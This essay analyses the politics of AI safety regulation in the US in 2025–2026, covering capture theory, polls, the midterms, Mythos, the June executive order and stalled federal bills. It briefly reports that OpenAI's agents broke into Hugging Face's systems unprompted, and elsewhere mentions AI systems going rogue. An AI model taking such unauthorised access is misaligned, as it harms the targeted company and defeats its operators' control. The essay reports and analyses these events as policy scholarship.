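Regulatory capture occurs when firms shape the rules that govern them for their own benefit. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), concluding that regulation is generally "designed and operated primarily for" the industry's benefit. Stigler reasoned that an established industry often prefers rules against new competitors to a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts newcomers to share it. Ordinary voters seldom resist, since each loses only a little. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies this reasoning to technology and argues that special rules for AI would entrench the largest companies, and that general law on fraud and injury already covers most harms.

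A regulation can serve a company's interests and still have a good purpose. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle pointed to laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported them on moral grounds, and bootleggers gained a day without legal competition. Politicians could cite the Baptists' reasons while satisfying both groups. In AI policy, safety campaigners resemble the Baptists, and a leading lab could resemble both groups. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was about to sell shares to the public.

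Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture" because its requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He thinks they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Fixed costs do take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If testing and audits cost $10 million a year, they would take 2% of revenue at a company that earns $500 million and 0.02% at one that earns $50 billion.

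Most small companies would probably never pay, however. Amodei's plan is aimed at frontier models, and the existing state laws apply their heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The FRONTIER Act would also vary its requirements with a developer's size. Scott Franklin, the bill's Republican cosponsor, says it focuses on "only the handful of companies" at the front (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A firm that adapts a small model to answer a bank's customers would be far below any of these thresholds. The companies with the most reason to worry are those just above the thresholds, such as a start-up trying to catch up with OpenAI.

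The effect on competition also depends on which rule Congress chooses. A waiting period would delay the company with the strongest new model and give its rivals up to three months to catch up. OpenAI's ceiling would also restrict the leader first. But a rule limiting how fast every company may advance could preserve the leader's position indefinitely. Capture theory predicts that Anthropic and OpenAI would favor this last rule over the other two. Amodei has proposed both this rule and a waiting period.

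Amodei answers the charge by arguing that voluntary restraint fails if even one company defects, so a law has to cover everyone. The plan would also leave companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they had followed every rule. A company seeking mainly to protect itself would more likely ask for immunity in exchange for accepting regulation. Sacks also wants to keep liability, but he and Amodei disagree about whether it is enough. A company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent one.

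Exempting small models would answer Sacks's criticism, but VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about small models too, especially those that users can download and strip of their safeguards. Newsom raised a similar objection to SB 1047.

The evidence supports Sacks's charge less than it supports the opposite complaint, that large companies weaken the rules that apply to them. Lobbying by large companies helped remove audits from SB 53, and Anthropic's leaked draft would have made it hard for the government to block a model. Weakening rules in this way is still capture in Stigler's sense, but it harms the public more than it harms small competitors.

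### Why no federal law had followed

The simplest explanation is that the agreement was too recent. Only eleven weeks separated Amodei's two essays, and Congress spent much of that time on the midterm campaign. Newsom took a year to go from vetoing SB 1047 to signing SB 53. In September, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate but might take a long time. This explanation can't be ruled out yet, but it explains less well why the Thune and Klobuchar bill was already stuck, since that bill would have required far less than Amodei wanted.

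Another possibility is that the companies' agreement was too shallow. They had not settled who could block a model or how to measure one, and a legislator asking for the industry's position would have heard several. Those disagreements could delay an ambitious law, but Congress could have passed a narrower one without resolving them. The companies already tested their models for catastrophic risks, and OpenAI and Anthropic had accepted reporting duties in three states. Congress could have enacted those duties nationally. Yandle's theory also suggests that a rule with both moral and commercial supporters should have good prospects, and the theory requires only some overlap between the two groups, not full agreement.

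Division among officeholders is the more convincing explanation. Trump and Johnson resisted new rules, while Thune wanted a narrow law. Another Republican senator, Josh Hawley, was investigating AI's "existential risk". Mike Rogers, the party's Senate candidate in Michigan, said Amodei's warning had convinced him "we must slow down development". Democrats agreed that the matter was urgent but disagreed on whether to regulate the labs or stop them. Basu thought federal consensus was unlikely before early 2029, whoever controlled Congress.

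This fits the prediction that a measure should suffer when the people whose consent it needs are split. It also means agreement in one industry can't make up for disagreement in government, just as support from the leading companies did not save the plan for an AI regulator in August. The accord supports the same point, because six competitors signed it on the same day once Trump wanted an agreement that created no legal duties.

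But Trump's opposition might have been enough even without a split among Republicans. The split matters most if he would veto a bill, because Republicans could join Democrats to override him only if they united behind Thune. Stanton quotes two experts who disagree about how firm the party's resistance is. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the administration to veto anything Congress passes, while Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks Republicans may now be willing to cooperate.

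Congress has not made a final decision on any of these bills, so the thirty-day coding rule can't yet produce a result. The new Congress will provide a better test. If time was the problem, a narrow law on testing and reporting should pass in 2027. If the companies' agreement was shallow, they should start opposing each other once a serious bill specifies a threshold and a regulator. If officeholders are the obstacle, the companies' support will make little difference until Trump changes his mind or enough Republicans vote to override him.

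## Public opinion, AI capabilities and other rival explanations

Almost every outcome so far has at least one plausible explanation besides a split among elites. Gavin Newsom may have vetoed SB 1047 because he feared losing the AI industry, and Congress may have failed to pass a law in late 2026 because Trump was likely to veto one. To judge these explanations fairly, we need outcomes that we would expect if one of them were true but not if elite divisions were the cause.

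### Issues that voters notice

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that companies usually win on issues that voters ignore. Much of his evidence comes from rules on hostile takeovers in Europe and Japan. Few voters follow takeover law, so politicians gain little by mastering it. Managers know it well and can shape the rules through lobbying, informal working groups and journalists who rely on them for explanations. When an issue's salience rises, meaning that the public pays more attention to it, politicians start to compete for votes and the managers' expertise matters less. Culpepper contrasts takeover rules with executive pay, which made headlines and was much harder for managers to control.

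If Culpepper is right, AI companies should do well in private negotiations and badly in public fights. Several episodes fit this prediction, including the removal of audits from SB 53 in late amendments that few voters could have noticed, and the 99–1 defeat of the moratorium on state laws after its opponents focused the debate on children and musicians. SB 1047 fits less well, because the governor vetoed it, as the industry wanted, despite national press coverage. Culpepper could reply that few Californians would base their vote on SB 1047, however many articles they saw. That is reasonable, but Culpepper used newspaper coverage to measure salience, so the reply requires a different measure of it.

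The best test of public opinion in 2026 came on November 3, when voters in 41 local contests decided directly on measures affecting data center construction, which no governor or committee chair could block. The journalist Adam Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that they approved 27 measures restricting or opposing data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them. The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas. Public opinion decided these contests, but none of the main AI safety measures has gone to a popular vote.

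### How often public support becomes law

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, is the best-known study of whether American voters get the laws they want. They collected 1,779 survey questions, asked between 1981 and 2002, on whether people favored a specific change in national policy. For each question, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and people at the 90th percentile of income, and scored the positions of 43 powerful interest groups. Then they checked whether the government made the change within four years.

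Gilens and Page found that support from average citizens, looked at alone, predicted whether a policy change was adopted. It made almost no difference once they controlled for the preferences of affluent people and interest groups. In that regression, the coefficient for average citizens fell to 0.03, compared with 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. A change had about an 18% chance of adoption if 20% of affluent people favored it, and about a 45% chance if 80% did.

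Critics point out that the rich and the middle class mostly want the same things. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) found in *When Do the Rich Win?* that majorities of both groups agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. Gilens has argued that getting what you want because richer people want it too isn't influence. That is true, but with so few disagreements, it is hard to measure each group's influence separately.

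The study also doesn't show that elites, in the sense used here, control policy. Its "economic elites" are roughly the top tenth of earners, most of whom have no direct access to a governor. Its most useful finding for AI is that changes supported by 80% of the public became policy only about 43% of the time, so the failure of a popular AI bill doesn't necessarily need a special explanation.

### What voters said about AI in 2026

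Polls in 2026 found broad support for AI rules but differed on how much voters cared. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports a Future of Life Institute survey of Republicans. *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (Newsweek, 2026) cites Gallup on data centers. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cites the NBC exit poll, and Mills reports findings from Cygnal, a Republican polling firm.

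| Poll | Who answered | Question, as reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, May | Republican voters | Should the government test AI models for safety before release? | 79% in favor |
| Future of Life Institute, May | Republican voters | Should it be able to block models that threaten national security? | 87% in favor |
| Gallup, May | Americans | Do you oppose building an AI data center in your community? | About 70% opposed |
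| NBC exit poll, November | Midterm voters | Were AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in your vote? | 56% yes |
| Cygnal, November | Midterm voters | What drove your vote? | 1% AI, the lowest of any option |

Kahn gives no sample size for the Future of Life Institute's poll, and Mills gives none for Cygnal's, so we can't calculate the polls' margins of error. Neither article quotes the full questions, and wording can greatly affect the results. In 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, found that 65% of Californians supported SB 1047. The California Chamber of Commerce found 28% support and 46% opposition after telling people that the bill could make small start-ups pay large fines for not following bureaucrats' orders.

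The NBC and Cygnal results are probably compatible, because a voter can consider AI a major factor and still name the cost of living as the main one. NBC also asked about AI together with data centers, which affect electricity bills. Cygnal's question is the better guide to how many votes AI changed, but NBC's result shows why a politician might still worry about AI.

Even strong feelings about AI don't necessarily lead to safety laws. They may lead an Ohio town to block a data center, for example, but that doesn't make developers test their models. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* argues that people worried about catastrophic risks are a "very junior partner" in the coalition against AI, because environmental and labor groups have more members and bigger lobbies.

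### Did AI decide the midterms?

WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) counts 256 House seats for Democrats to 169 for Republicans, and 55 Senate seats to 44, with a few races not yet called. AI was part of the campaign. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found ads about holding tech companies accountable in 136 federal and gubernatorial races, compared with two Democratic ads mentioning Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against the industry and had reason to find a trend, but the increase is too large to dismiss. Most of the ads linked tech companies to the cost of living or corruption rather than to catastrophic risks.

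Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, considers the result a mandate. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) argues that voters backed AI guardrails and shouldn't have to wait until 2028 for them. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* also attributes the Democratic victories partly to anxiety about AI.

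The journalist Shakeel Hashim is more doubtful, and thinks AI decided few people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, 2026). Voters also had a simpler reason to vote against Republicans. The AP Voter Poll found that most voters were exhausted and exasperated by Trump (PBS News, *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections*, 2026).

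Newsweek's evidence that AI hurt Republicans is weaker than it looks. The magazine rated every member of Congress from AI skeptic to AI booster and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost were boosters. To judge whether AI hurt them, we would also need to know how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were boosters. In the same ratings, the two parties were close on AI safety and far apart only on data centers.

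The results of individual races are also inconclusive. In October 2025, Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* described the congressional campaigns of Scott Wiener and Alex Bores as a test of whether supporting AI safety attracts donors or leads to a heavy defeat funded by tech money. Wiener won a seat in the House. Bores lost a primary after Leading the Future, the industry's main campaign network, spent $8.2 million against him. However, the winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

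Public opinion alone can't explain why Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53, since both bills had public support. It may still have made politicians more willing to act. Mills reports that Governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania became more skeptical of data centers as the election approached.

Roll-call votes in 2027 could separate the effect of voters from that of elites. If voters are driving the change, members from competitive districts should become more supportive of AI safety laws than retiring members, even when both groups hear from the same party leaders and donors. If elite opinion is driving it, support should change similarly in both groups.

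### Capable models and reluctant regulators

Hashim's own explanation, in Transformer's *Trump’s AI executive order was inevitable*, is that AI capabilities forced the June 2026 order. On this account, models would eventually become powerful enough to threaten national security, but opponents of regulation denied this and so had no policy ready for such a model. When Anthropic's Mythos showed that they were wrong, even an administration that hated regulation had to respond.

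The content of the order supports this explanation. It covers hacking ability, which Mythos had just demonstrated, and leaves out biological weapons, which safety campaigners had worried about for years. If the order were only the result of those campaigners winning a power struggle, it would probably have covered both. Senator Ted Cruz, who had tried in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI, also began urging Congress to "address catastrophic risk".

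But Mythos was just as capable on May 21, when Trump canceled the signing, as on June 2, when he signed. A dangerous capability puts pressure on a government to act but doesn't determine how. Officials could have licensed models, restricted exports or asked for early access, and they disagreed about all of these. Sacks and the chief executives who called Trump had no better information about Mythos than Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did.

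The lack of a statute has a partly different explanation. Trump could sign a voluntary order alone, while a law also needed Congress. The order also dealt with the most urgent problem by giving defenders time to fix software before attackers got a similar model. That made a statute less urgent and may have reduced the pressure to pass one.

The government also treated similar models differently. Kahn reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, according to tests by the company and the British government's AI Security Institute. The White House blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, but it did not apply the same scrutiny when OpenAI expanded access to GPT-5.5. This may be partly because Mythos was somewhat stronger and came first. Relations with the government may also have played a part, since Anthropic was in a bitter dispute with the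 Pentagon.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 should have been an even stronger shock than Mythos, because OpenAI's agents broke into the company's systems without anyone telling them to. With Mythos, the danger was what someone might do with a model that Anthropic was holding back. Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown and the White House accord both followed the attack, but the accord was again voluntary.

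AI safety laws can pass without shocks like these, as they did in California and New York in 2025, before either event. Shocks also don't guarantee a law, since Congress still hadn't passed one more than four months after the attack. They have more influence on which problems politicians take up. For example, the European Parliament added rules for foundation models after the release of ChatGPT.

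A future incident that affected several governments at once could provide a cleaner test. Governments with very different internal politics should respond in much the same way if capabilities and incidents are what matter, and differently if elite divisions matter more.

### The fear of losing investment

The political scientist Charles Lindblom thought business had power over governments even when no company lobbied. He argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that governments can forbid companies to build dangerous products but can't order them to provide the jobs and growth that governments need to stay popular. Officials therefore avoid policies that might discourage investment. In *The Market as Prison* (1982), Lindblom added that businesses punish such policies automatically, without needing to intend it. An executive may cancel a project only because a new law makes it unprofitable,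 and an official who foresees the cancellation may drop the law before anyone complains.

Lindblom's theory could explain why SB 1047 failed even if donors never made the phone calls that many of the bill's supporters suspect. But if business can win without leaving evidence of its influence, the lack of such evidence can never count against the theory. Dahl made a similar complaint about theories of hidden ruling elites. A better test is whether officials are more cautious where they have more investment to lose and where companies can leave more easily.

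Newsom had some reason to worry that AI companies would leave California. In his veto message he noted that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and OpenAI had warned in its August 2024 letter that SB 1047 might lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave. But as Wiener pointed out, the bill would have applied to any developer doing business in California, so a company could not have avoided it by moving its headquarters to Texas. That weakened the threat to leave, although companies could still have opened their next offices elsewhere.

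Illinois, where no leading AI company has its headquarters, passed the strictest of the three state laws, as Lindblom would lead us to expect. New York fits less well. The largest labs aren't based there either, but Governor Kathy Hochul still insisted on weakening the RAISE Act.

Lindblom's theory fits the European case less well. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. He withdrew the threat within days, the EU adopted binding duties, and OpenAI later signed the code of practice. Few AI companies would give up a market of about 450 million people over a testing requirement. The theory better fits France, where the government worried more about Mistral failing to grow than about American companies leaving.

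Data centers are an even harder test, because they involve huge investments in particular places. After the midterms, Hashim relayed a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned growth in US data center capacity. If officials feared losing investment more than anything else, we would expect them to defend these projects, but some turned against them when voters did. One reason may be that data centers provide few permanent jobs. Participants in Cygnal's focus groups described them as "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works".

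### Spending money and supplying information

AI companies relied on political donations as well as governments' fear of losing investment. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) calculates that AI developers and a few wealthy individuals gave more than $180 million to political groups before the midterms. This total includes money from Anthropic, much of which supported candidates who wanted regulation. Gage counts $72.3 million in spending by AI-focused super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections. Groups favoring safety rules or opposing the industry's power spent $44.4 million of it, and those favoring light regulation spent $27.9 million.

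Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. Its opponents had more success, but Gage warns that most of their targets were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, so it is hard to separate the effect of the money from that of the national swing toward Democrats. The results at least show that large donations did not give industry opponents of regulation control of the election.

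Companies might also influence officials by supplying technical information they lack. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested one version of this idea using 2,664 public comments from 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence overall, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. Companies therefore don't seem to overwhelm regulators with evidence through public comments. The study doesn't cover private meetings, where the industry may have a bigger advantage.

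### Vetoes, Senate rules and badly designed bills

Most bills fail, whoever supports them. About 12% of the AI bills introduced in state legislatures in 2025 became law, according to the trade group CCIA. If institutions explain these failures, AI safety measures should pass where they face few institutional obstacles, even if elites are equally divided everywhere.

The American record fits this explanation well. California, New York and Illinois each had a Democratic governor and Democratic majorities in both chambers, and a simple majority could pass a bill. Congress has passed nothing comparable, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Federalism also let supporters try in several states, so California's veto of SB 1047 did not stop New York from passing a frontier AI law the next year.

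Senate rules and Trump's veto may soon stop new federal laws even if Democrats agree on everything. With 55 senators, Democrats would need five Republicans to end debate on a bill. To override a veto, they would need 12 more senators and 34 more House members than WilmerHale had counted. Hashim still expects Congress to pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027, and thinks the election made Trump more likely to sign one. Leicht, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, also considers the period between the midterms and the next primaries the best time to pass an AI law. If a bill passes then with much the same supporters and opponents as in 2026, timing will be a better explanation than a new split among elites.

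Institutional rules and elite divisions aren't always rival explanations, since a veto matters only when someone with the power to use it objects. The two are easier to distinguish when the conflict is between parties. If 45 Republicans block a bill that 55 Democrats support, the Senate's 60-vote rule explains the failure without any division within either party.

Some bills may also fail because they are bad. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a ban on new data centers until Congress passed laws making AI "safe and effective". Transformer points out the bill never defined either word and didn't discuss how to reach an international treaty. But better drafting would hardly have saved it, because the Republican Congress had no interest in a moratorium.

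The merits of SB 1047 are harder to separate from its politics. Its exemption for small models probably wasn't decisive, since SB 53 has one too, but its liability provisions may have been. Researchers could test this by asking independent lawyers and engineers to rate bills before the final vote, with the sponsors' names and the companies' positions removed. If low-rated bills failed even when elites agreed on them, then quality would affect whether bills pass, apart from any divisions among elites.

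### Competition with China

Trump cited the American lead over China as a reason for canceling the May signing. The argument is serious because a rule that slowed American developers but not Chinese ones could help China catch up, and American officials cannot make Chinese companies follow it.

But competition with China can't explain why Trump signed almost the same order twelve days later, because China was no less of a competitor in June. The shorter review period made the order less burdensome, so concern about China may have affected its terms. Officials also cite China to support opposite policies. Cruz did so when he tried to block state AI rules, and security hawks do so when they ask for stricter controls on American chip companies.

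Both sides can use the threat from China to support their position, so we can't use it to predict which side will win. We could learn how much the threat matters by seeing what officials do when it changes. If China adopted testing rules as strict as those in an American bill, people who had opposed the bill mainly because of China should drop their objections. If they found another reason to oppose it, China was probably not their main reason.

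### Are divisions a cause or a channel?

All these rival causes can also divide elites. A frightening AI model may alarm one official and not another, and an angry public may persuade some members of a party to break with their leaders. The division might then be only how AI capabilities or public opinion affect the law.

There are three simple possibilities for a shock such as Mythos:

- **Separate causes:** the new model → the measure, and an existing elite division → the measure.
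- **Channel:** the new model → an elite division → the measure.
- **Side effect:** the new model → an elite division, and the new model → the measure, with no arrow from the division to the measure.

Suppose a serious AI incident raises a safety bill's chance of passing from 10% to 40%. If the chance stays at 10% when the bill's opponents remain united after an incident, the incident helps the bill only by splitting them. If the chance rises to 40% whether or not they split, the split is a side effect. If splits raise the chance even without an incident, they are also a separate cause. There are far too few AI safety laws to calculate this, and opponents who split may differ from those who don't in other ways, such as how much money they stand to lose.

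Dated documents can help test whether AI capabilities created the division over the June 2026 order. If capabilities did, officials should have changed their positions after learning about the Mythos model. Bessent seems to fit, since he began calling urgent meetings in April. Sacks had opposed AI regulation long before, so Mythos didn't create his opposition. Mythos apparently produced the split by changing some officials' positions and not others'.

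Even if Mythos is the reason there was an order, the disagreement over it had a separate effect on its timing and probably its terms. Kahn reports that Sacks attended briefings on the order that week and indicated he would not oppose it, but then called Trump to object. Neither the model nor public opinion changed noticeably in those few days. If Sacks had kept to his earlier position, Trump might well have signed on May 21.

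Divisions among donors can have several causes. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a $25 million donation to the Leading the Future network after a backlash from OpenAI's staff. The investor Ron Conway also regretted donating, according to his adviser Jay Carney. Hashim blames the network's troubles above all on its failure to foresee that AI systems would go rogue and that voters would want regulation. But the staff backlash seems to have been the immediate reason for Brockman's decision, and employees could have objected even if the polls hadn't changed.

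A division among elites can be decisive even if it is itself the result of another cause. If Mythos could produce an order only by splitting Trump's advisers, there would have been no order without the split. But there would have been no order without Mythos either, so elite divisions don't replace the technology as an explanation. To find out how much each contributed, historians will need the memos that Bessent and Susie Wiles, then Trump's chief of staff, wrote in April and May 2026, and any polls that aides showed Trump before he signed.
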